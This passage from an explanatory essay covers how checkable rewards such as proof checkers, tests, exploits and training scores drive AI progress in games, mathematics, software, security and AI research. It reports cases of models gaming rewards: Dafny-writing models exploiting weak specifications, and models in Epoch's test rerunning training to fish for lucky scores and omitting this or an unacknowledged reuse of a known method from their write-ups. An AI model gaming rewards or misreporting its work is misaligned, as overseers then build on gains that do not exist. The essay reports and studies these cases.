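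Nim has a complete solution. A player writes each heap's size in binary and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move will lose against perfect play, because any move makes some count odd and the opponent can always make them all even again. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the winning first move is to remove the whole heap of nine.

The trained network could tell winning from losing positions about 90% of the time in five-heap Nim and over 60% of the time in six-heap Nim. With seven heaps it did no better than chance, even though that version has only 645,120 positions, compared with roughly 10^172 in Go. Part of a chess or Go board usually gives some idea of who is ahead, but in Nim, hiding a single heap can make it impossible to tell from the rest. A network that has learned most of the pattern therefore gets almost no reward for it, as with the password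 in the previous section.

These experiments were small, and the failure depends on how the game is presented to the network. On the demonstration page *NIM*, a network that is also given the previous position can learn a winning rule: restore the balance that the opponent's last move upset. Exact rules and an unambiguous result are not enough for a network to learn good play if it cannot easily represent the pattern behind it.

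### When the right move depends on other people

The minimax guarantee no longer holds in general-sum games, where the parties' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road each score 1 if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, and −1 if they choose differently and crash.

| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
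|---|---|---|
| **Keep left** | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| **Keep right** | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

If a share *q* of drivers keeps left, then keeping left scores 2*q* − 1 on average and keeping right scores 1 − 2*q*. The better choice depends on *q*, which varies by country and cannot be worked out from the table. In self-play, a small accidental majority for one side grows until every copy agrees. "Everyone left" and "everyone right" are both equilibria, so a program that learned to keep left could score perfectly against its copies but crash in France, where people drive on the right. A minute of watching real traffic would correct the habit, which more self-play would only strengthen. Developers of self-play driving can write the side of the road into the simulator, but drivers also follow many unwritten conventions.

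*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) is the main test of this problem in a large game. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of a map of Europe and give orders to all their units at the same time. "No-press" means they cannot talk. The paper's program, DORA, learned without human data. A player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders in a turn, so DORA uses a neural network to propose a manageable number. It then tries variations on the best of them, calculates an approximate equilibrium among the candidates and trains on the result.

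They first trained DORA on a two-player version, France against Austria, with the same map and rules. In 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it beforehand, it scored 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. A program trained only to exploit DORA beat it in about 90% of games, but self-play had still surpassed human players despite the enormous number of possible moves.

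The seven-player results were very different. The researchers placed one program among six copies of another, so equal skill would give the single program a score of about 14.3%. SearchBot was an earlier program built on human games. The "human-started" program also began with human games but improved by reinforcement learning.

| Single program | Six opponents | Score of the single program |
|---|---|---|
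| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot did terribly against six copies of DORA, which suggests that DORA was not simply a weak player. The two DORA runs, which differed only in their random starting points, also did badly against each other. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that each run probably settled on its own conventions. In Diplomacy, one player can support another's attack, but only with an order that exactly matches the attacker's, so two players who would both gain from cooperating may fail because they expect different moves.

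Seven-player Diplomacy is zero-sum, since the players divide a fixed total score, but the guarantee applies only to two players. With three or more, two of them can gain together at the expense of a third, so the relationship between those two resembles that of the drivers. Self-play still produced superhuman programs for six-player poker, probably because poker players have little need to cooperate. Alliances, trade negotiations and coalition politics depend on cooperation at least as much as Diplomacy does, while air combat between two aircraft is closer to chess.

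The opponents in the seven-player test were programs that had learned from people rather than people, but the test still gives some idea of what human data is for in such games. The human-started program scored more than three times as much as DORA against SearchBot. It did best when the researchers kept the network that proposed its moves fixed at its imitation of human play. Reinforcement learning then improved its choice among moves that people might make. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a follow-up that also begins with imitation and keeps its planning close to human play. Both approaches use human games mainly to learn what other players are likely to expect, and use trial and error to find the best reply.

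## Mathematics, software and computer security: proof checkers, tests and working exploits

Theorem proving, like a board game, has exact rules for which steps are legal, and it has no other players whose habits a learner must know. Software and computer security have no complete rulebook, but a computer can run a program or an attempted break-in and record what happens. Feedback in all these fields comes quickly and takes few resources, but it is more conclusive in some than in others.

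| Task | Verifier | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | Proof checker | The stated theorem holds in every case | Whether it is the intended theorem, and worth proving |
| Write a program | Test suite | The program works on the tested inputs | All other inputs, and whether people can maintain the code |
| Break into a system | Working exploit | The system has a usable flaw | Whether a defender would have noticed |
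| Secure a system | Failed attacks | Those attacks do not work | Every other attack |

### How a proof checker scores an attempt

A formal proof spells out every step down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic (Hales, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026). Checking so many steps by hand is impractical, so mathematicians use software. Their most popular choice is Lean, a programming language for definitions, statements and proofs. Taylor says in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) that the main reason to use Lean is Mathlib, its library of already checked mathematics.

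Suppose the task is to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean displays what the prover may assume (*a* = 2*r* and *b* = 2*s*) and the goal, which is to find a whole number *t* with *a* + *b* = 2*t*. The prover proposes *t* = *r* + *s*. The goal becomes 2*r* + 2*s* = 2(*r* + *s*), which a command for routine algebra proves. If the prover had proposed *t* = *r*, the goal would have become 2*r* + 2*s* = 2*r*, which isn't true in general, so no legal steps could prove it. Once no goals remain, a small program called the kernel checks the whole proof again. The reward is 1 if the kernel accepts it and 0 otherwise.

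Lean gives no partial credit, so a proof with one gap scores the same as nonsense. The list of remaining goals helps a little, because a learner can see which parts it has finished. But finishing one part doesn't guarantee progress, since the rest may be impossible to prove.

The checker also does not verify that a statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. Someone might write that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A false statement has no proof, so in training it is less dangerous than one that is accidentally too easy, which lets the learner earn its reward for proving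 the wrong theorem.

The checker itself can also have bugs. Xena mentions one in Lean that could have let a false proof through. The usual protection is to run the same proof through several independently written checkers.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced AlphaProof, which combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. The goals still to be proved replace the board position, and the next proof step replaces the move.

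AlphaProof started with a language model trained on human text, not from random play. Its exercises came from about a million problems that people had written in ordinary language. Few of these existed in Lean, so the developers trained a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to translate them, which produced AlphaProof's 80 million formal problems. Even a bad translation could be useful, because it was still a mathematical statement. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, and Lean could check either result.

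AlphaProof needed problems but no solutions for this training. Whenever Lean accepted a proof, training made the steps in it more likely, which helped the system with harder problems. Human data therefore supplied the language and the exercises, but AlphaProof got most of its practice in proving from its own attempts.

AlphaProof kept training during the competition. It generated variations of each contest problem, such as special cases, and trained on the proofs it found for them until it could solve the original. Easier variations give the system something it can solve when every direct attempt fails, much like placing the generals close together in early games of Generals.io.

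At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems took up to three days on a problem, whereas contestants have nine hours for all six. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. AlphaProof was therefore below the best human competitors, and according to Nature Asia, its developers acknowledged difficulties with other kinds of problem.

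Others soon went further with similar methods. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports that Harmonic's Aristotle system reached gold-medal level in 2025 and proved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that people had failed to solve for decades.

### The results of late 2026

By the end of 2026 AI had moved from competition problems to the most famous questions in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the function

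ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers *s*. According to the hypothesis, every zero of this function has real part ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It implies that the number of primes up to *x* stays within roughly √*x* of a standard estimate.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof found with the company's AI, Claude. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks that is probably more Lean than people had ever written.

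The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had already examined. Several proof checkers then accepted the argument, including two that have been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false one. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports separate checks on all 175,187 files, which found no errors. These checks also confirmed a shorter, 76,000-line version that appeared on 25 November.

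People could be sure the proof was correct before they understood it. Rubinstein's draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems, was 265 pages long on 22 November and rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. A system with a complete verifier can receive the correct reward even when its work is well beyond what its users can follow.

The proof also came much earlier than forecasters expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that forecasts on Metaculus put a proof in the 2040s as recently as July, and in 2035 just before the announcement.

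A few days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The question, open since the late 1970s, concerns two quantities called the determinant and the permanent. For a table of numbers with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. A computer can find the determinant of a large table quickly. The proofs establish that no method can compute the permanent using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the table. Both proofs come with versions in Lean.

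OpenAI's October release suggests how widely this ability extends. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. They estimate the average computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. Almost all the results came from a single AI agent with a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

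OpenAI has withdrawn three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code. But Lean code does not always mean that Lean has checked the main result. Xena counts about 38 papers, out of 290 theorems with code, where the code does not state the main theorem. For example, the code for a paper on Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, proves only a corollary.

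A fast search can find simple counterexamples, which might explain such results, but AI does not seem to depend on counterexamples any more than people do. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the forum writer djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. AI and people together had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in OpenAI's release.

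### What people supplied, and what Lean cannot score

People chose the questions, and a list of 4,000 open problems is valuable human data because it records what generations of mathematicians thought important and could not solve. People also wrote most of the definitions. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added the theory of the zeta function and a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib. Without such a statement, the checkers would have had nothing to compare Alpöge's theorem with.

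AI now writes definitions too, which makes the final check harder. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof runs to thousands of pages. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the theorem could be proved from them, since a careless definition would probably have made it false. This is decent evidence, but it is weaker than Lean's check of the proof itself.

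Human guidance is harder to measure. In the letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes thinking of combining two approaches from a simpler setting and steering the work towards a similar situation, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Other results also built on human research. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) traces Alpöge's work with Tristan Buckmaster on the Navier–Stokes equations to a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Most of OpenAI's October results needed only one prompt, so step-by-step guidance is evidently not always necessary. But all these models had learned from human text, including much of the mathematical literature.

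If the reward depends only on Lean accepting a proof, proving a landmark theorem earns the same reward as proving the product of two random 40-digit numbers. A developer could also reward difficulty, but difficulty is a poor measure of value because infinitely many hard statements give nobody a reason to care about them. Usefulness in later proofs might be a better measure, but it takes longer to observe.

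So far, people have mostly made this choice themselves. According to Lean's website, people set the direction of Tau Ceti, the library that Axiom used, through written roadmaps, while AI writes and reviews the code and Lean's kernel checks the proofs. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalisation but warns that doing it badly would waste resources or cause lasting damage. An AI could therefore be superhuman at answering mathematical questions and still need people to say which answers they want.

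### Rewards from running code

Most software has no precise statement of what it should do, so developers usually score it with tests. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the correct one. A sorting program, for example, should turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. The reward may be 1 if every test passes, or the share of tests that pass.

Tests can only sample a program's behaviour. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs, and a test suite may try a hundred of them. This is often enough to catch ordinary mistakes, which tend to show up on many inputs, but it can miss a fault that appears on one input in a billion.

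Formal verification closes this gap by proving that a program meets a written specification on every possible input. But the method depends on the quality of the specification. If the specification requires only that a sorting program's output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

Tan ran into this problem when training language models to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The share of attempts that earned the reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their work in response to the verifier's messages, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%, a far more believable gain.

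Good specifications take experts a long time to write. Tan cites a project in which expert mathematicians spent a month translating the statement of a single theorem into Lean. Proofs about software are also often three to ten times as long as the code they cover. Developers have therefore mainly used formal verification for small, critical components, such as cryptography and the core of an operating system. This may change if AI reduces the work of writing proofs.

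### Tasks that a model sets for itself

A supply of programming tasks with good tests is itself human data, and two projects have tried to do without it. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues had one language model both invent tasks and solve them. Each task concerns a short program, an input and the resulting output, such as a program that reverses a list and doubles each number, the input 1, 2, 3 and the output 6, 4, 2. The model sees part of this and has to work out the rest:

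- the output, from the program and the input
- a possible input, from the program and the output
- the program, from several examples of inputs and outputs

Running the code shows whether the answer is right. The model also earns a reward for inventing a task:

reward for the task = 1 − share of attempts that solve it

The reward for a task is the fraction of attempts that fail, or zero if they all fail. A task that the model solves in one of eight attempts therefore earns 0.875, one that it solves in four earns 0.5, and one that it always solves earns nothing. This discourages both trivial and impossible tasks, so the tasks become harder as the model improves, as they do in self-play.

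Zhao and colleagues started with a seven-billion-parameter model that already specialised in code. Its average score rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming benchmarks and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics benchmarks, though it trained on no mathematics problems in the process. The paper's title is a little misleading, because the model had already learned from human text and code. The method removed only the human-written exercises and answers used in the later training.

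The other project, *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) by Yuxiang Wei, Sun and colleagues, applied the idea to whole repositories of real code. In one role, a model introduced a bug and specified the correct behaviour with tests. In the other, it tried to repair the bug so that the tests passed. The model's score rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults from open-source projects, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-bench Pro. It also did better than a version trained on issues written by people.

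Both experiments show that a model can generate useful practice for itself, but neither took it past the best human programmers. Self-set tasks are also limited by what their verifier can check. A confusing design that will slow down every later change is harder to score than a bug that breaks a test.

### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, studied how much tests miss (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). Four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a software project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects. They would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the automatic tests, because the changes were badly written, broke other code or did not properly fix the original fault.

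That figure already allows for the maintainers' considerable inconsistency. They also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had adopted. The rejection rate for current AI systems is probably lower, because the ones tested dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not revise their work after criticism, which human contributors normally do.

The gap still affects training, because a model rewarded only for passing tests gets full reward for the rejected half too. More training on the same tests therefore doesn't favor code that people would accept over code they would reject. A better reward for maintainability might measure how quickly others can change the code later, but that result would take months instead of seconds.

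### Why a working exploit is its own proof

Computer security is one of the few strategically important fields where success is almost as easy to recognise as in a game. An exploit uses a flaw in a system to do something its owner has forbidden. In a test, evaluators can put a random 128-bit code where only an intruder could read it. If the AI reports the code, it must have got in, because guessing would succeed only once in about 3.4 × 10^38 tries. No expert has to judge the AI's approach. The evaluators can also run thousands of copies of the target at once and restore each one after an attempt.

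In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported that this Anthropic model solved 73% of its expert-level security exercises. The institute also built a simulated company network that requires 32 steps to take over, and estimated that a person would need 20 hours to do it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

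*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, an earlier model turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Tan reports that Mythos Preview also found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. People may have missed it only because nobody had time to read all the code so closely, so finding it is clear evidence of superhuman thoroughness but weaker evidence of superhuman insight.

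Real intrusions are harder to practise than the ones in these tests. The institute's network had no active defenders, whereas a real company may notice a failed attempt and change its systems. A learner would then be unable to try again from the same position. It is also harder to tell whether an attacker went undetected than whether the attack worked, because an investigation may start months later.

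### Why defence is harder to score

A defender has to stop every possible attack, because an attacker needs only one that works. If *n* independent attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident only that such attacks succeed less than about 3/*n* of the time. After 3,000 failed attacks, the success rate could still be as high as 0.1%, and an attacker with 10,000 attempts would then almost certainly get in. This bound also assumes that future attacks resemble the tested ones. The attacks on KataGo showed that a system can withstand every opponent it has trained against and still lose to a new one.

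A defender also has to keep the system useful. An AI rewarded only for resisting attacks could switch off the server, so the reward also needs to include tests that the service still works. Formal verification can rule out whole classes of flaw, but only if the specification covers them and the hardware behaves as assumed.

However, defenders can use the same verifier as attackers. The owner of a program can have AI search it for exploits before release, repair each flaw and check that the exploit no longer works. Owners usually have the source code and can search for as long as they like, which gives them an advantage over outsiders. They lose it if customers are slow to install the repairs. The balance between attackers and defenders therefore depends partly on how fast organisations act, which training AI on exploits will not change.

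### The cryptography statement

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before the announcement and did not publicly name the algorithms or describe their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both brought forward their switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

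The UK cyber agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, 2026). The findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the news site Bloomingbit.

Cryptography lies between mathematics and hacking as a source of feedback. A tester can check a practical attack by encrypting a message with a secret key and seeing whether the AI recovers it. But many important attacks only make a cipher easier to break in theory. Reducing the work from 2^128 steps to 2^100 is a serious discovery, yet nobody could run the attack to check it. Researchers would have to test it on a smaller version of the cipher or prove how many steps it takes. Cryptographers have spent decades looking for weaknesses in the main algorithms, so finding a new one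 is better evidence of superhuman insight than finding an old bug in a rarely read file.

### Learning from outcomes, searching and working faster

*Rethinking Verifiability* distinguishes two ways to use a verifier. Developers can train a model on many problems with checkable results, which may help it with problems it has not seen. Or a system can make many attempts at a single problem and keep whichever one passes, with or without training.

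The second method can achieve a lot by itself. Tan gave an unchanged language model a program that split Lean programming tasks into parts, returned Lean's error messages and organised repairs. The model's pass rate rose from 46.2%, with direct repair alone, to 69.2%. Tan also mentions Goedel-Prover, which made as many as 25,600 attempts at its hardest problems. So many attempts are practical only because Lean can reject the failures without human help.

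The clearest evidence for learning from outcomes comes from tests of the same model before and after training. *Absolute Zero* and the study of the model that repaired its own bugs both made this comparison and found moderate gains. AlphaProof went further by training during the contest, but it also searched heavily, so its medal score does not show how much each contributed.

Anthropic's 13-million-line formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem was mostly an advance in speed and scale. Xena's *FLT* (2026) describes how the AI followed a 1995 account of the proof. Buzzard was already formalising a more modern proof, so people knew how to do such work but were much slower at it.

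The new theorems are harder to classify. OpenAI's model used only three hours of computing per result, which suggests that it already had considerable skill and did not depend on an enormous search. Some of that skill may come from imitation, since combining known techniques can be enough to prove a new theorem. The Riemann proof adapted an older argument for a related problem, but Claude also contributed steps that astonished Alpöge. Claude could have learned the older argument from human text, but it could not have learned there whether the new steps would work.

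In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the development of better AI. The hacking results offer some support, because according to Tan, Mythos Preview received no explicit security training and became good at security as its general coding skill improved. But much of ordinary software engineering can't be definitely tested. METR's maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed every test.

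## AI research: training runs as experiments

To test an idea for training language models, a researcher changes some code, trains a model and measures how well it predicts text it has not seen. A computer can do all of this without a laboratory or a human judge, restart from the same point and try many ideas at once. AI research resembles ordinary programming in these respects, but a test suite finishes in seconds, while an informative training run can occupy many processors for hours or days. 1,000 successive rounds take three and a half days at five minutes a run, and eleven months at eight hours a run. Researchers can save time by using small models, but the results may not hold for large ones.

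### The loop on a bounded task

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project is a simple version of automated AI research. An AI agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit only if the model improved. According to the newsletter Natural 20, the agent runs about 100 experiments in a night.

The score is the number of bits per byte:

bits per byte = −(sum of log₂ *p*) / (number of bytes)

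Here *p* is the probability the model gave each piece of an unseen text before seeing that piece. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every byte a probability of one half would score 1. This score suits trial and error because even a small improvement in the model lowers it.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, runs a similar loop on many programs at once. A language model proposes changes to algorithms or code, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the search continues from the programs that scored well. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes in its overview of earlier work that AlphaEvolve produced improvements on mathematical and computing tasks.

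The startup Recursive has gone further with a system that runs many lines of research in parallel, combines the promising ones, and checks whether each gain came from luck or reward exploitation before building on it. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) gives results on three tasks.

| Task | Score | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a small model for five minutes on one processor | Bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
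| Train a small model to a fixed quality | Time | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| Speed up 235 routines for graphics processors | Closeness to the estimated hardware limit of 1.0 | 0.699 | 0.754 |

Several dozen people and hundreds of their AI agents produced the previous best solution to the first task. It needed roughly 1.3 times as much training as Recursive's to match the result of Karpathy's original overnight run. The gain on the second task is under 3%, but contestants had already spent two years cutting the record time from 45 minutes. These results are superhuman by the standard of the best organised human effort, though only on the tasks in the table.

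These results do not show that the system came up with new principles. Its best solution to the first task combined many changes, including some to the model's structure, short-term memory and training schedule. Recursive also started the system from a much cruder program, and the system still overtook the community's solution. The company points out that this may not be independent rediscovery, because the underlying language models may have already learned the public techniques.

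Recursive chose tasks with clear scores, little noise and quick experiments. In *Import AI 462*, Clark thinks the most important question is whether such results are possible where goals are vaguer and take longer to evaluate.

Such a loop can be pure search, like repeated attempts at a single proof, with no retraining of the language model that proposes the ideas. But in AI research the search produces a better way of training models, so the next model can benefit.

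### Noise and scale

Running the same training code twice gives slightly different scores, because random numbers set the model's starting state. Therefore, part of the skill of AI research is telling a real gain from a lucky run.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* compares how well 18 models do this. The company gave them a version of the training contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. The agents had to bring a small model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, below 3.28, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a typical probability of 3.8%. They worked without internet access, for up to eight days, on eight processors. The starting program needed 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best with 2,726 steps, which closes most of the gap:

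(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 82%

Another Anthropic model, Opus 5, closed 54% of it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36%. To claim a record, an agent had to train its program eight times from fixed random seeds and reach an average loss below 3.27859. Because this threshold was slightly below 3.28, only about one in a thousand claims would succeed by luck alone.

Nearly all the models found the same good ideas, and none found a fundamentally new method. They differed in how they treated the evidence. Weaker models dropped an idea after a single bad run, or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was wrong. Stronger ones repeated borderline experiments and returned to rejected ideas after the rest of the program had changed. In 42 runs, the agents worked out that two versions are easier to compare when they start from the same random seed, because much of the noise then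 affects both equally.

More careful experiments do not solve the problem of scale. Suppose method A needs 20% less computing than the standard method at every size. Method B needs 10% more in a small test, but this figure falls by five percentage points with every tenfold increase in size. A does better in the small test, but in a run a billion times larger, B needs 35% less computing than the standard method. A loop that rewards only the small test would discard B.

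Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that methods from such contests would work in real model training. Some do, such as Muon, a training method that came out of the contest and has since helped to train the large Chinese model Kimi K2. But finding out which methods work takes large, expensive runs. According to Amazon, Recursive has signed a multi-year, $410 million computing deal with Amazon's cloud business.

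### Inventing a method

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a harder test by the research group Epoch AI. It asked whether a model could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had never seen it. Epoch gave each of them 3,000 hours of processor time and a strong existing method to improve on, and cut them off from the internet. The result was the share of the human gain that the model achieved:

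(model's method − existing method) / (SDPO − existing method)

GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35% on a generous reading, but its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% at equal training time. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. On average, the best of ten runs of an unchanged method scores about 1.5 standard deviations better than the method's true mean. Transcripts show that both models recognised the problem and went ahead. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. An automated laboratory that accepted such reports would base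 its next experiments on gains that do not exist.

The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried the same but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither fully solved the task, and Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the paper's text. A lack of ideas therefore cannot fully explain these results, since the models also had trouble making a known idea work.

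The test covers a single, demanding innovation. SDPO is known because it worked, so the comparison leaves out the human projects that spent as much and found nothing. The 15% therefore does not mean Sol is 15% as good as a typical researcher. Still, Epoch's task had a numerical score, and that was not enough. When each trial is expensive and very few ideas work, even a clear score gives the learner little guidance.

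### Research without a score

Kirgis and colleagues also removed the numerical target. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results like conference submissions. One question was how to control the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike the data it learned from. The agents ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and had six days for each question, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for experiments.

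The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But the agents then dismissed their most ambitious hypotheses after small, weak tests. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

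AI reviewers had pointed out many of the faults that Kirgis and colleagues later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but did not start again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a model that judges research better than it conducts it could provide a reward for training. They note that their data cannot settle whether the AI reviewers judge research well, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

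Human reviewers would be a slow and noisy substitute. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also answered the same questions in their own way. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. These results describe the models of mid-2026, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test Opus 5 and Fable 5.

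### Acceleration at Anthropic

An AI that cannot lead a research project may still speed one up considerably. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this effect. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

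METR estimates that Anthropic's progress on an index combining many benchmarks has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and it tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

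Outsiders cannot properly check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but not on this study, explains why. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better algorithms. If each used to contribute half, and only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Better algorithms in turn require both labour and experiments. In Cotra's simple model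 the two count equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With computing power unchanged, a two- to threefold increase in this rate takes four to nine times as much labour, assuming the rate grows with the square root of labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because ideas get harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. If research depended more on experiments and labour had an exponent of one third, the same increase would take 8 to 27 times as much labour, so faster researchers would achieve less without more processors.

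### Choosing a direction

These findings are consistent if AI now does much of the work that can be scored quickly, while people still make many of the decisions that can't be.

| Part of the research | What can score it | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a routine | Running time, and a check that the output is still correct | Seconds to minutes |
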